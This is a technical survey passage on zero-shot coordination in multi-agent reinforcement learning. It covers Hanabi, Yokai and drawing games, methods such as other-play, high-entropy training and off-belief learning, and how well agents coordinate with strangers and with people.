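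People have that expectation, at least in a small test. Ma and colleagues had ten university students each give hints in 15 games, then guess from one another's hints. The students got no feedback, so they could not learn a partner's code, but they still guessed correctly 75% of the time. Attention agents that matched similar cards guessed correctly from 77% of the students' hints, although they had never trained on human play. Agents with the standard network did little better than chance. The attention agents chose the same card as the human guesser in 80.7% of games, compared with 40.7% for the standard agents.

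The researchers tested only the attention agents that had learned the human-like code. A designer who trained one agent without checking might have trained one that learned the opposite code. To choose the right agent, the designer needs to know something about people that is not part of the game.

The form in which agents receive the features also matters. In another version of the game, each player had three cards, each with a single number from 0 to 19. Agents that received each number as a separate category scored 0.81 with training partners but only 0.36 with strangers. Ma and colleagues then encoded the numbers so that nearby ones looked alike to the network, and these agents scored 0.92 with training partners. Again there were two codes. Some agents put both hands in ascending order and matched the cards lowest to lowest and highest to highest, while others reversed one of the hands.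 Agents scored about as well with strangers who used the same code as with training partners, but the average across all strangers was 0.52.

### Sketches and large populations

A drawing can resemble its subject, so a stranger may be able to recognise it. *Drawing with Strangers* (Kim, 2026) studied whether agents that communicate by drawing use this resemblance. A sender sees an image and draws 20 straight lines. The receiver sees the drawing and must choose, from ten candidate images, the one in the same class as the sender's image. The two images are different examples of that class, such as two handwritten 7s, so the agents cannot rely on exact details.

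Kim trained 16 separate groups of agents of each size. Every member communicated with every other member of its group in both roles, but never with outsiders. Training stopped when members of a group understood one another 95% of the time with handwritten digits, or 60% of the time with small photographs of animals and vehicles. Because all groups had to reach the same level, larger groups did not gain an advantage simply by communicating better among themselves.

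| Images | Agents per group | Success with strangers from other groups |
|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 1 | 0.229 |
| Handwritten digits | 256 | 0.898 |
| Photographs | 1 | 0.157 |
| Photographs | 64 | 0.460 |

Random choice would succeed 10% of the time. An agent in a group of one communicates only with itself, so it can use any set of lines its own receiver can tell apart. In a larger group, many receivers have to understand the same drawing. According to Kim, agents then come to rely on what the images look like because a private code is harder to maintain with every partner.

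Several measurements support this explanation. As the groups grew, their members drew less alike, but the difference between groups shrank. The drawings also became more similar to reference sketches that a program had made only to resemble the images, not to communicate. Agents whose drawings were closer to these references were better understood by strangers, with correlations between 0.50 and 0.74 in absolute value. The amount of training rose roughly in proportion to the number of agents, although the number of possible pairs rose with the square of that number. Training would probably have grown faster if agents had learned a separate code for each partner.

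When only one side of the conversation varied, with many senders training with a single receiver or many receivers with a single sender, strangers understood each other only slightly better as the group grew. The single agent's habits could still shape the whole group's code. The effect of group size persisted when Kim changed the number of lines, the number of candidates and when training stopped. Enlarging the individual networks did not have a comparable effect.

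Training agents in a large population does not give arbitrary symbols the same meaning to agents trained separately. In *Cultural Evolution Drives the Emergence of Conventions in Neural Emergent Communication* (2026), populations of 10, 100 and 1,000 agents learned to name objects. Communication succeeded between 96% and 99% of the time, and a measure of how far the agents followed common conventions was between 91% and 92% at every size. These figures measure agreement within a population, and separate populations of any size could still settle on different words.

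Drawings have not removed the symmetry either, because a group that always drew a 3 to mean "7" would earn just as much as one that drew a 7. Resemblance makes some codes easier to learn across many partners, so training is more likely to produce those codes than others with the same reward. The groups in Kim's experiments also used the same kind of network, the same image collections and the same drawing program, so an outsider who perceives images differently might not benefit as much. People can't easily recognise the drawings, which remain highly abstract even in the largest groups.

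### Looking at the same object

In some tasks, players have no reason beforehand to prefer any option, but they can still coordinate if they see what their partners are paying attention to. *Grounded Joint-Attention Other-Play for Zero-Shot Coordination* (Benintendi, Ruhdorfer et al., 2026) illustrates this with the Card Alignment Game, in which two players have to choose the same card out of five. They deliberate for seven steps and then choose privately. During training, each player sees the colours and positions in a different random order, so neither "always choose green" nor "always choose the leftmost card" works.

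MATE adds two components to other-play. Each agent receives a map of where its partner's network directed its attention in the previous step, converted to the agent's own ordering of the cards. An extra training objective encourages each agent to attend to objects that its partner will soon attend to. Calculating this objective requires a detector that identifies the relevant objects during training.

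| Method in the Card Alignment Game | With a training partner | With strangers |
|---|---|---|
| Self-play | Perfect | Chance |
| Other-play | Chance | Chance |
| MATE | 0.872 | 0.823 |
| MATE without other-play | Perfect | Chance |
| MATE without the partner's attention map | Chance | Chance |
| MATE without the objective for attending to objects | Chance | Chance |

Chance here is 0.2. The comparison with ordinary other-play is somewhat uneven because those agents received no information from their partners during the deliberation. A more informative comparison is with the agents that received the attention map but not the extra objective. They also stayed at chance, so access to a partner's attention was not enough for them to learn to use it.

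Attention gives the agents a common history within the game, which they can use to single out a card even though the rules do not make any card special. Players in a repeated game can build on an earlier match in much the same way. The choice of card is still arbitrary, but the agents make it together after they have met. This requires a map to highlight the same card for both agents. The system guarantees this by converting the map, so the agents do not have to discover what it refers to. They also need to respond to it in compatible ways. If both always switched to the card the other had just looked at, they could keep exchanging cards.

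MATE also helped in a foraging game where two agents have to reach the same apple to collect it. It scored 0.460 with training partners and 0.446 with strangers, while self-play scored 0.229 with strangers. Several apples are often equally good targets, and agents that hesitate between them run out of time.

In Overcooked V2, only one agent sees the recipe, and its partner has to infer the dish from that agent's actions. With partners they had not trained with, MATE agents scored 132.2, other-play agents 116.8 and self-play agents 104.2. The bonus for random actions that Forkel and colleagues used reached 125.3 at its best setting. The margins of error for that method and for other-play are larger than 10 points, so MATE's advantage is less certain than in the card game. The agents' fields of view overlapped for only about 262 of the 400 steps, which limited how often they could use each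 other's attention.

All the agents in these experiments were trained with the same method and had direct access to each other's attention maps. A person or an agent from another developer would not normally provide such a map. Benintendi and colleagues have not tested whether their agents could coordinate with people.

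## How are Hanabi agents trained to respect symmetries, and how well do strangers then play?

Hanabi's symmetries are the 120 ways to rename its five colours, so designers can list them before training starts. They have used that list to change what agents see during training and to change the networks themselves. A newer approach needs no list and instead makes agents act so randomly in training that they do not settle on arbitrary conventions. It has raised the average score between strangers in two-player Hanabi to 24.45 out of 25. The same methods do much worse in another card game, and agents that agree with each other do not always play well with people.

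### Giving each player different colour names

Hu and colleagues implement other-play by renaming the colours separately for each player. At the start of every training game, the program draws a random renaming for each player and keeps it until the game ends. A red card might look blue to one player and green to the other. The program translates each player's colour hints back into the real colours before they take effect, so both players are in the same game and only the colour names differ.

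If the agents start using the convention "a blue hint means play your second card", a hint that looks blue to the first player will look blue to the second in only one game out of five. The convention usually fails, so training does not reinforce it. Agents can still learn a rule such as "a colour hint points to a playable card", which works under every renaming of the colours. Training in this way maximises the other-play objective, and designers can add the renaming to any self-play algorithm.

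Hu and colleagues added other-play to the Simplified Action Decoder (SAD), then the strongest learning algorithm for Hanabi. They also tried an auxiliary task in which agents predicted whether a card was playable, safe to discard or unknown. For each method they trained twelve agents, using four network designs and three random seeds, and had every pair play 10,000 games.

| Training method | With a training partner | With strangers | With strangers, leaving out the worst agent |
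|---|---|---|---|
| SAD | 23.97 | 2.52 | 3.02 |
| SAD and other-play | 23.93 | 15.32 | 18.28 |
| SAD and auxiliary task | 24.09 | 17.65 | 21.09 |
| SAD, auxiliary task and other-play | 24.06 | 22.07 | 22.49 |

Self-play scores hardly changed. Hanabi has conventions that treat all colours alike and work almost as well as any others, whereas players in the lever game have to give up a tenth of the reward to avoid an arbitrary choice.

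Symmetry explains only part of the improvement. The auxiliary task, which involves no renaming, improved play between strangers more than other-play did. Hu and colleagues suggest that it encourages agents to act on grounded information. The training algorithm also matters. In the 2025 experiments on learned equivalences, agents trained by other-play with the same 120 renamings averaged only 8.61 with strangers.

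Other-play removed clashes like the one over the fifth colour, where one self-play agent's signal for "discard" was its partner's signal for "play". Some disagreements remained, mostly among the larger networks. The smallest networks cooperated almost perfectly with one another, while more complex ones developed a wider range of strategies. One agent used every colour hint to mean "play your fifth card", which treats the colours alike but is still hard for a stranger to guess.

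Hu and colleagues had also tried training agents in populations and training them to reason a fixed number of steps about their partners. Neither method worked well with strangers. Agents that reasoned five steps ahead scored 2.04 with strangers and only 7.22 with their training partners.

### Building the symmetry into the network

Other-play gives agents a reason to treat the colours alike, but it does not guarantee that they will. Muglich and colleagues guarantee it by averaging a network over renamings. Let ψ be the network, x what the player has observed, and G a set of renamings. The averaged network is

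S(ψ)(x) = (1/|G|) Σ g⁻¹ψ(gx)

where the sum runs over every renaming g in G. For each one, the program renames the colours in the observation, runs the network, and translates the colours in the output back. It then takes the average of all the results.

The set G must be a group, which means that it contains the reverse of each renaming and the result of doing any two renamings in a row. Renaming the colours in the observation by a member of G reorders the terms in the sum and renames their outputs to match. The averaged network therefore respects every renaming in G, even if the original network did not. Averaging does not change a network that already respected them.

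Using all 120 renamings would mean running the network 120 times for each decision, so Muglich and colleagues used two smaller groups of renamings. With the five colours arranged in a circle, one group contains the five rotations of the circle, and the other contains those rotations and the five mirror images. The researchers also averaged the networks' memory of earlier moves over the renamings.

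Some agents trained with random renamings from one of these groups and used the averaged network only in the test. Those trained with the group of ten scored 16.08 with strangers and lost all three lives in 19.7% of games. Ordinary other-play agents, which trained with all 120 renamings, scored 15.32 and lost all three lives in 30.8% of games.

Designers can also apply the average to a trained agent without training it further. The table shows the scores with strangers before and after averaging over the group of ten. Independent Q-learning is a simpler self-play method, and off-belief learning trains agents to interpret past moves as if a fixed policy had chosen them.

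| How the agents were trained | Original network | Averaged network |
|---|---|---|
| SAD | 2.52 | 3.61 |
| Independent Q-learning | 10.53 | 13.62 |
| Other-play | 15.32 | 16.48 |
| Off-belief learning | 23.77 | 23.89 |

Averaging does not change agents that already respect the symmetries fully, so the other-play agents' improvement indicates that random renaming had left some asymmetry in them.

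The three-action game shows how averaging can help an agent that learned an arbitrary convention. An agent whose partner always takes the first action estimates the payoffs of the three actions as 2, −2 and 1. Swapping the first two actions gives −2, 2 and 1, and the average is 0, 0 and 1. The agent then chooses the third action, which is the best symmetry-respecting choice. But if the network outputs probabilities instead of estimated payoffs, averaging turns "always take the first action" into a coin toss between the first and second, and two such agents earn 0 on average.

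Muglich and colleagues warn of the same problem in Hanabi. If an agent behaves very differently under different renamings, the average may be close to random play. This may be partly why the SAD agents, with their highly specialised conventions, gained only about a point.

### Using randomness to prevent arbitrary choices

The approach of Forkel and colleagues does not require the designer to know any symmetries. It relies on entropy, a measure of how random a choice is:

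H(π) = −Σₐ π(a) log π(a)

Entropy is zero if an agent always takes the same action and highest if all actions are equally likely. Many training algorithms add a small entropy bonus, scaled by a coefficient α, so that agents keep exploring. Forkel and colleagues raise α well above the usual values, and after training they have each agent always take its most probable action.

They prove that every Dec-POMDP has a finite threshold for α, above which training converges to a single policy from any starting point. This policy respects all the symmetries of the game. Independent runs therefore play as well with each other as with themselves.

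The theorem describes an idealised form of training, in which the agent stores a separate adjustable number for every action after every possible history and follows the exact gradient continuously. The original version of the paper also covered training in separate steps with noisy gradient estimates, which is closer to practice. Forkel and colleagues withdrew that part because of a mistake in the proof, though they still believe the result is true.

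The threshold exists because the reward can have many separate peaks, one for each arbitrary convention, while the entropy bonus has only one, at completely random play. As α grows, the bonus has more weight and the separate peaks merge.

That the remaining policy respects the symmetries follows from its being the only one. Let F(θ) be the direction in which training pushes an agent with parameters θ. A symmetry φ leaves rewards and entropy unchanged, so renaming the agent also renames the push:

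F(φ(θ)) = φ(F(θ))

If training comes to rest at θ\*, then F(θ\*) = 0. Then F(φ(θ\*)) = 0 too, so training also comes to rest at the renamed policy φ(θ\*). There is only one resting point, so φ(θ\*) = θ\*.

A policy with so much randomness may score poorly, but it can still rank the actions correctly. At the resting point, the probability of action a after history τ is

π(a | τ) ∝ exp(Q(a | τ)/α)

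where Q is the total reward the team can expect after that action if everyone continues to follow the policy. With α = 10, an action worth 10 is only about 1.1 times as likely as an action worth 9. If the agent always takes its most probable action after training, it will choose the better one every time.

In the three-action game, Forkel and colleagues found a threshold between 1.0 and 1.2. Above it, each player gives the first two actions equal probability, so the third action has the highest average reward and is the most probable. Both players choose it once the randomness is gone.

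The guarantee holds only if the entropy bonus for each decision counts that decision's randomness and not randomness later in the game. A common alternative adds entropy to the total reward, so agents also gain by reaching situations where they can act randomly. Forkel and colleagues show that this can encourage symmetry breaking. In their example, a payoff of 2 in the three-action game leads to another round with ten actions that all give zero reward. Agents then have an extra reason to match on the first or second action, because they can earn more entropy bonus in the additional round.

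### Near-perfect scores between strangers in Hanabi

Hanabi has too many histories for an agent to store a number for each, so Forkel and colleagues used neural networks trained with independent PPO, a standard algorithm. They compared a coefficient of 0.01 with one of 0.05 (0.08 for five players). In the tests with strangers, every player came from a different training run.

| Players | Low entropy: training partners | Low entropy: strangers | High entropy: training partners | High entropy: strangers |
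|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 24.51 | 15.45 | 24.48 | 24.45 |
| 3 | 24.76 | 3.57 | 24.48 | 24.28 |
| 4 | 24.59 | 0.31 | 24.34 | 24.10 |
| 5 | 24.09 | 0.32 | 23.32 | 21.27 |

With two players, the higher coefficient lowered the self-play score by 0.03 points and raised the score with strangers by 9. The best earlier result with strangers was 24.30, from a variant of off-belief learning. A two-player run of high-entropy training took a little over 40 hours on one graphics processor, compared with more than 240 hours for six levels of off-belief learning.

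The low-entropy agents did worse as the number of players grew, since more strangers had to share the same conventions. High entropy prevented most of this decline, though a gap of about two points remained with five players. A different network, which processes public and private information separately, reduced that gap to 0.14 points and raised the score with strangers to 23.59.

The low-entropy result for two players is less certain than it looks in the table. In an appendix, Forkel and colleagues report a score with strangers of 22.78, rather than 15.45, for what appear to be the same settings. Each figure comes from only four training runs, and one unusual run affects several pairings. The high-entropy result was much more stable, at 24.45 in one set of runs and 24.48 in the other. High entropy therefore clearly improves play with strangers, though the size of the improvement is uncertain.

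Besides entropy, the score with strangers also depends on how much training relies on the critic, a second network that predicts future rewards. If the critic's predictions happen to favour one colour, the agent may learn to favour that colour too. With α at 0.05, relying somewhat more on the critic reduced the score with strangers from 24.48 to 16.18, while the self-play score stayed at about 24.5. When training used only the rewards that agents actually received, the estimates became noisier and both scores fell to 14.96.

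Agents trained with different values of α were almost perfectly compatible if both values were high and close together. Networks that remember only their latest observation needed a much higher α than networks with a longer memory. Forkel and colleagues suggest that agents with little memory have trouble working out what a partner means, and so depend more on specialised conventions. In the cooking game Overcooked, scores with strangers sometimes kept improving as α rose to 0.50, whereas earlier studies had used at most 0.1.

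### When too much randomness hides the best policy

High entropy prevents agents from breaking symmetries but does not always lead them to the best policy that respects them. In an example from Forkel and colleagues, two players each choose one of three actions. They earn 3 if both choose the first or both choose the second, 2 if both choose the third, and nothing if their choices differ. The best policy that respects the symmetry is to choose the third action.

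When α is very high, a partner takes each action about a third of the time, so the first and second actions each earn about 1 on average and the third about 0.67. The players learn to value the first two equally and above the third, so after training they choose between those two at random and earn 1.5 on average. The third action is better only if the partner takes it reliably, which doesn't happen when training is this random.

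The formula for the resting point shows why high entropy also fails in the cat-and-dog game when revealing the pet carries a large penalty. At α = 8.1, Bob guesses a revealed pet correctly with probability 0.71, bails out with probability 0.23 and guesses wrongly with probability 0.06, so his response earns about 6.7 points on average.

If revealing reduces the payoff by 3, Alice can expect 3.7 points, more than the 1 point for bailing out. If it reduces the payoff by 8, she can expect to lose 1.3 points, so she bails out. Revealing would be better only with α below about 4, but the agents still settle on arbitrary codes at that level.

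### Yokai

A larger failure occurs in Yokai, the card game that Wolski and colleagues used to compare implementations of other-play. In *The Yōkai Learning Environment*, Ruhdorfer, Bortoletto and colleagues (2026) developed it as a test of coordination between strangers because Hanabi scores were already so close to the maximum.

Players have to arrange face-down cards into groups of the same colour. On each turn, a player secretly looks at two cards, moves one card, and then either turns over a hint card or places a face-up hint on a card. A hint may show several colours, and players can place it on a card whose colour it does not show. A player can end the game early. If the groups are complete, every unused hint is worth extra points, but if they are not, the team loses almost everything. The players therefore need to judge how much they both know.

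Ruhdorfer and colleagues trained twelve agents with each method on a small version with nine cards and three colours. To separate coordination from memory, they let agents keep seeing the colours of cards they had already looked at. These scores are for two players and use the best of five levels for off-belief learning.

| Method | With a training partner | With strangers |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary self-play | 7.5 | 1.6 |
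| High entropy | 7.5 | 4.1 |
| Other-play | 6.6 | 4.8 |
| Off-belief learning | 4.5 | 2.8 |

Five people who played 25 games without the memory aid averaged 5.7, but this sample is too small for more than a rough comparison.

Of the three special methods, high entropy gives the best results with strangers in Hanabi and other-play the worst. Ruhdorfer and colleagues report that other-play does best in Yokai, clearly ahead of off-belief learning but ahead of high entropy by less than the margin of error. With three players, high-entropy agents learned to end the game immediately and scored 0.9, both with training partners and with strangers. Forkel and colleagues had similar difficulties with two players, where closing the gap required an α so high that the agents could no longer learn to play well.

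Results in Yokai also show that an incomplete list of symmetries can hurt play with strangers. Rotating the whole layout by 90 degrees leaves the game unchanged, as does renaming the colours. Other-play agents trained with only colour renamings scored 7.6 with training partners but 2.1 with strangers, not much better than ordinary self-play. Those trained with only rotations scored 4.8 with strangers, the same as those trained with both. Even the combined list omitted other symmetries, such as mirror images of the layout, which may account for part of the remaining gap.

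### Do agents that agree with each other also play well with people?

A high score between agents from separate training runs shows that agents trained by the same method are compatible. People did not learn the game that way, so they may use different conventions.

Hu and colleagues tested this in 2020 with 20 members of a board game club, who knew Hanabi but were not experts. Each person played one game with an agent trained by other-play and the auxiliary task and one with a published self-play agent, in random order. The players were told nothing about how either agent worked. Two people played each deck, one with each agent, so that neither agent had easier decks.

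People averaged 15.75 points with the other-play agent and 9.15 with the self-play agent, with standard errors of about 1.2 points. The other-play agent scored higher on 15 of the 20 decks, tied on two and scored lower on three. This is strong evidence that people did better with that particular agent.

The self-play agent had scored 20.99 with agents trained from other random seeds. A designer who looked only at that result would have expected the agent to cooperate well with people too.

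The trial was too small to show that other-play generally helps people. It used only one agent of each kind, and the two agents differed in other details of their training. People also had just one game to get used to each agent. Their average scores are not comparable with the averages of 22.07 and 20.99 for pairs of agents, because teams with a human kept their points after losing their third life, while games between agents count as zero in that case. Teams with a human lost their third life in 45% of games with the other-play agent and 85% with the self-play agent, so their averages could not have exceeded 13.75 and 3.75 if those games had counted as zero.

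A larger trial in 2021 was less favourable to other-play. In *Evaluation of Human-AI Teams for Learned and Rule-Based Agents in Hanabi*, Siu, Peña and colleagues had 29 people each play three games with the other-play agent and three with SmartBot, a program that follows hand-written rules, without telling them which was which. Scores with the two agents did not differ significantly, but the players clearly preferred SmartBot and trusted it more. Scores rose in the second half of the session, probably because people were learning to play with their partners. Siu and colleagues note that many participants considered themselves experienced players, and experienced players may expect a partner to follow familiar conventions.

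In *Ad-Hoc Human-AI Coordination Challenge*, Dizdarević, Hammond and colleagues (2025) made larger tests possible by training substitutes for human players. The substitutes first learned to imitate people from more than 100,000 two-player games on the website hanab.live, then improved through self-play, with a penalty for departing too far from the imitated play. Each agent played 1,000 two-player games with the substitutes, and a team that lost its third life scored zero.

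| Agent | Average score | Median score |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary self-play | 10.16 | 14 |
| Other-play | 13.91 | 19 |
| Off-belief learning | 21.04 | 22 |
| Human substitutes with each other | 22.76 | 23 |

The other-play agent's average is well below its median, which suggests that it often played well but sometimes lost all its lives. Off-belief learning came close to the substitutes' own score without using any human games. It also beat the 19.41 average of an agent trained to cooperate with an imitation of people based on the small public sample of games.

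These results apply mainly to people who play like the users of hanab.live. All the games followed the H-group conventions, a collection of strategies that the site's players learn and combine. Dizdarević and colleagues showed that the substitutes choose moves much like these players do, but have not yet compared the substitutes with real people as partners.

These tests did not include the high-entropy method. Forkel and colleagues report near-perfect scores between agents trained by their method, but no games with people or human substitutes. Their theorem implies that separate training runs can converge on the same policy, but it gives no reason to expect that a person would understand that policy.

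## Can a convention respect every symmetry and still be arbitrary?

In 2020, Hu and colleagues trained Hanabi agents with other-play, and one of them used a hint of any colour to mean "play your fifth card". This convention respects the symmetry between colours, but a stranger could not guess it. "Play your fourth card" and "discard your first card" would respect the symmetry too, and renaming the colours does not turn any of these meanings into another.

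A team has ten such meanings to choose from, since the hand has five positions and there are two things to do with a card. Rank hints allow even more freedom, because no symmetry of Hanabi exchanges the ranks. A team could give each of the five rank hints any of the ten meanings without breaking a symmetry, which makes 10⁵ = 100,000 possible codes. Symmetry therefore narrows the possible meanings of a hint but doesn't determine which one a team uses.

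More sensible conventions can clash in the same way. Other-play agents usually name a card's rank when they want a partner to play it. For *Off-Belief Learning*, Hu and colleagues trained an agent to name the colour instead, by giving it extra reward for colour hints early in training. Either convention can treat all five colours alike. Other-play agents averaged 22.81 points with a rank-hinting agent from their own batch of training runs, but 4.05 with the colour-hinting agent.

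### Interpreting past moves as random play

Off-belief learning, the method the 2021 paper introduced, doesn't require a list of symmetries. Arbitrary conventions can form in self-play because what a hint means depends on when the sender gives it, and when the sender gives it depends on how the receiver will interpret it. Any meaning that both sides expect can therefore sustain itself. Off-belief learning breaks this circular dependence by fixing in advance how agents interpret past moves.

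The designer chooses a starting policy π₀. The agent then learns a new policy π₁ under two assumptions:

- Everyone has followed π₀ up to now.
- Everyone will follow π₁ from now on.

The first assumption is false when two such agents play together, since both have followed π₁ from the start. The agents make it anyway so that they infer no more from a partner's moves than they could if π₀ had chosen those moves.

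After a history τᵢ, player i considers every course τ that the game might have taken. The player's belief in each is the probability it would have if everyone had followed π₀:

B(τ | τᵢ) = P(τ | τᵢ, π₀)

The value of an action a is the reward that the team can expect under this belief:

Q(a | τᵢ) = Σ_τ B(τ | τᵢ) [ R(s, a) + Σ_τ′ P(τ′ | τ, a) V(τ′) ]

Here s is the current state in τ, τ′ is the course of the game one step later, and V(τ′) is the reward to expect from there if everyone follows π₁. The new policy favours actions with higher values:

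π₁(a | τᵢ) = exp(Q(a | τᵢ)/T) / Σ_a′ exp(Q(a′ | τᵢ)/T)

The temperature T controls how strongly the agent favors better actions. When T is close to zero, the agent almost always takes the best action. If several actions tie for best, it chooses among them with equal probability.

Hu and colleagues prove that for any π₀ and any T above zero, exactly one policy π₁ satisfies these equations. The proof applies to games of limited length in which players take turns, and it works backwards from the end. At the last decision there is no future play, so the value of each action depends only on the rewards and on the belief, which π₀ fixes, and these values determine π₁ there. One step earlier, the only future decision is the one just determined, and the same reasoning continues back to the first move. In self-play this calculation cannot start, because the right belief at the last decision depends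 on the policy for earlier moves, which has not been determined yet.

Two designers who use the same π₀ and the same T will therefore, in principle, arrive at the same agent. Uniqueness also preserves symmetry, by the same argument as for high-entropy training, so if π₀ treats all colours alike, π₁ does too.

### Why a random start leaves only grounded information

Suppose π₀ picks its moves at random, without regard to what it sees. By Bayes' rule, the belief is

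P(τ | τᵢ, π₀) ∝ P(τ) × ∏ₜ P(oₜ | τ) × ∏ₜ π₀(aₜ)

The last product is the same for every possible course of the game, so it has no effect on the belief, which reduces to the grounded belief. As T approaches zero, π₁ becomes an optimal grounded policy, the best way to play if nobody infers anything from a partner's choices.

Such agents can still inform each other on purpose. In the original cat-and-dog game, revealing the pet reduces the reward by 5. Bob assumes that Alice chose her action at random, so he learns nothing about the pet from the light and would bail out. If he sees the pet, he guesses correctly and the team earns 10 − 5 = 5. Alice knows that Bob will act sensibly on what he sees, so she reveals the pet instead of bailing out for 1. Independently trained off-belief agents all reached this solution and earned 5 with one another.

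In Hanabi, hints chosen at random are very slightly informative beyond their literal content. A player may only name a colour or rank that the teammate holds, so the number of legal hints depends on the hand. In *The Convention Gap*, Fukushima, Xiong and Moradi Pari (2026) simulated partners who choose at random among legal hints. Plays after these hints failed less often than the hints' literal content predicted, by at most about half a percentage point.

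Hanabi also has too many histories to calculate each belief exactly, so Hu and colleagues trained a network to predict a player's own cards, assuming that π₀ had made all the earlier moves. At each turn, the program draws a hand from these predictions and plays the agent's move in a simulated game with that hand. The partner responds with the current version of π₁, and the agent learns from the simulated rewards while the real game continues.

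### Adding conventions one level at a time

A designer can repeat the procedure. The policy learned from a random start is level 1. Level 2 uses level 1 as its π₀, so a level-2 agent interprets past moves as those of a partner who shares useful facts and plays sensibly on grounded information. If that partner passes up a move that looks good, the agent infers that the partner saw a reason not to make it. Level 3 builds on level 2 in the same way. Each level adds one round of inference, and independent training runs should add the same inferences in the same order.

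Hu and colleagues trained five agents at each level for two-player Hanabi. They also tested them with other kinds of agents, including one that had learned from online games to imitate people.

| Method | With a training partner | With strangers | With the rank-hinting agent | With the colour-hinting agent | With the imitation of people |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Other-play | 24.14 | 21.77 | 22.81 | 4.05 | 8.55 |
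| Off-belief, level 1 | 20.92 | 20.85 | 10.83 | 13.21 | 13.56 |
| Off-belief, level 2 | 23.41 | 23.24 | 15.99 | 18.74 | 16.03 |
| Off-belief, level 3 | 23.93 | 23.68 | 15.61 | 20.68 | 16.54 |
| Off-belief, level 4 | 24.10 | 23.76 | 14.46 | 21.78 | 16.76 |

A Hanabi team can score 20.92 without conventions, as level-1 agents do in self-play. The next three levels add about three points. Level-1 agents knew both the colour and the rank of more than 60% of the cards they played. For another 28% they knew only the rank, and the ones the researchers inspected were safe to play whatever their colour.

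At every level, agents did almost as well with strangers as with their training partners. Higher-level agents scored much better with the colour-hinting agent than with the rank-hinting one, and scores with the rank-hinting agent fell slightly after level 2. Inference from a random start therefore leads towards one style of play and doesn't prepare an agent for every reasonable partner.

By another theorem, going up a level can lower a team's self-play score by at most t_max × T/e, where t_max is the maximum length of the game. This bound approaches zero as T does. In practice, training errors can accumulate. In the cat-and-dog game, separate runs began to diverge above level 1. The researchers attribute this to situations that rarely occur in training. For example, a level-1 Alice almost always reveals the pet, so the next level has very few light signals to learn from.

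### When the players move at the same time

The uniqueness theorem does not cover simultaneous moves. In a game where two players each choose one of two actions and earn 1 if they match, the players have no earlier moves to interpret, so off-belief learning is the same as self-play and may settle on either action. Hu and colleagues suggest having the players move in order and hiding the first player's move from the second. That restores uniqueness, but a different order may produce a different policy.

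Off-belief learning can also produce a bad policy. Suppose the lever game has nine levers worth 1 and one worth 0.9, and T is close to zero. Player 2 assumes that player 1 pulled a lever at random, so each 1.0 lever has an expected value of 0.1 and the 0.9 lever has 0.09. Player 2 therefore picks one of the nine at random. Player 1 foresees this and does the same, since the 0.9 lever would never match. The team earns an average of 1/9, whereas other-play earns 0.9. The off-belief policy is unique and respects every symmetry, but it never picks the 0.9 lever, the only one on which strangers could agree. In their 2025 paper on expected return symmetries, Muglich and colleagues describe a similar failure in a repeated game with three levers, where the off-belief agents keep choosing at random.

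### Training all levels of reasoning at once

Level-k reasoning also builds a hierarchy on random play, but each level learns the best reply to a partner that plays one level below it in both past and future moves. A level-1 agent expects its partner to keep acting at random, so it has little reason to give hints. This partly explains why level-k agents did so badly in Hanabi in 2020.

Cui, Hu and colleagues (2021), in *K-level Reasoning for Zero-Shot Coordination in Hanabi*, trained five levels at the same time instead of one after another, which raised the top level's average score with strangers from 17.17 to 22.14 points. Adding an agent that learned the best reply to the whole hierarchy raised the score to 23.29, close to the 23.76 of off-belief learning at level 4.

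When the levels were trained one after another, each agent trained with a finished partner and learned that partner's peculiarities. The level-5 agent lost all its lives in 0.4% of games with its own level-4 partner, but in about 20% of games with level-4 agents from other runs. When the levels were trained simultaneously, the rate with agents from other runs was only 0.6%. Each agent's partner started out almost random and kept changing, so the agent could not depend on any particular code.

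Level 1 still averaged only 4.55 points with strangers, compared with 20.85 for off-belief learning. But Cui and colleagues' method has the practical advantage of needing neither a list of symmetries nor a simulator that can restart the game from an imagined hand. They offer an explanation for why it avoids arbitrary codes, but do not prove that separate runs will agree.

### Widening the meaning of "equivalent"

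One can also keep other-play and add more relabellings. The convention "any colour hint means play your fifth card" is unchanged by the 120 colour renamings because none of them changes a card's position. If one could also swap the fourth and fifth positions in what the players see and do, the team would probably score about as well as before, but its convention would be about the fourth card. An agent trained with this swap as well as the colour renamings could not rely on the fifth card.

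Muglich and colleagues define expected return symmetries to cover such cases. The definition uses the policies that score highest in self-play among those that choose actions by the exponential rule above, with a fixed temperature. A transformation of actions and observations is an expected return symmetry if it turns each of these policies into one from the same set. All ordinary symmetries qualify, and usually other transformations do too.

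The exponential rule matters because it gives every action some probability. If a policy never reached certain situations, a transformation could scramble its behaviour there without lowering its score, and that transformation would be no use for working out how to coordinate.

A larger set of transformations prepares an agent for more kinds of partner. If the set contains only the transformation that changes nothing, other-play is the same as self-play. But the set can also be too large. An agent trained with every conceivable transformation would mostly have partners that play badly, and it would learn the best reply to random play. Restricting the set to transformations that preserve a high score is meant to include the partners the agent might meet and leave out the rest.

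For Hanabi, each designer in the experiment worked alone and proceeded as follows:

1. Train six teams by ordinary self-play, then freeze them.
2. Choose 64 pairs of actions at random. For each pair, swap the two actions for both players.
3. Train a small network to alter what the players observe, so that the frozen teams score as highly as possible despite the swap. Extra terms in the objective favour transformations that combine well with others and that cancel out when applied twice.
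4. Keep the 11 transformations that best preserve the score, and use them in other-play.

| Training method | With a training partner | With strangers, mean | With strangers, median |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-play | 24.04 | 4.02 | 0.12 |
| Other-play with 120 colour renamings | 23.81 | 8.61 | 8.14 |
| Other-play with 11 learned transformations | 23.74 | 21.64 | 22.03 |

The learned transformations raised the score with strangers by 13 points compared with the complete list of colour renamings, with almost no loss in self-play. This is strong evidence that most of the remaining clashes between those other-play agents came from conventions unrelated to favouring a colour. The researchers also checked that the transformations did not turn good policies into poor ones. Applying them to the finished agents lowered the other-play value only from 23.59 to 23.34.

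The method leaves some arbitrary choices in place. It covers only one-to-one exchanges of actions and observations, and none of them changes "repeat" into "switch" in the two-lever game. The result also depends on the self-play teams each designer starts from. If all six happened to share a habit, comparing them might not reveal that it was arbitrary.

### Which conventions people and agents use

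A fall in score when partners change shows that a team relied on conventions, but not which ones. Fukushima and colleagues propose a more direct measure, the convention gap. For each card a player plays, they calculate the probability that the play will fail, using only the hints and the visible cards. The gap is the average of these probabilities minus the share of plays that failed.

For example, suppose a player knows from hints that a card is red or blue and is not a 1. The red stack has reached 1 and the blue stack 3, so only a red 2 or a blue 4 can be played. Given the visible cards, the card could be any of eight remaining copies, three of them playable, so playing it would fail with probability 5/8. If players in such positions fail much less often, they must be getting information from somewhere else.

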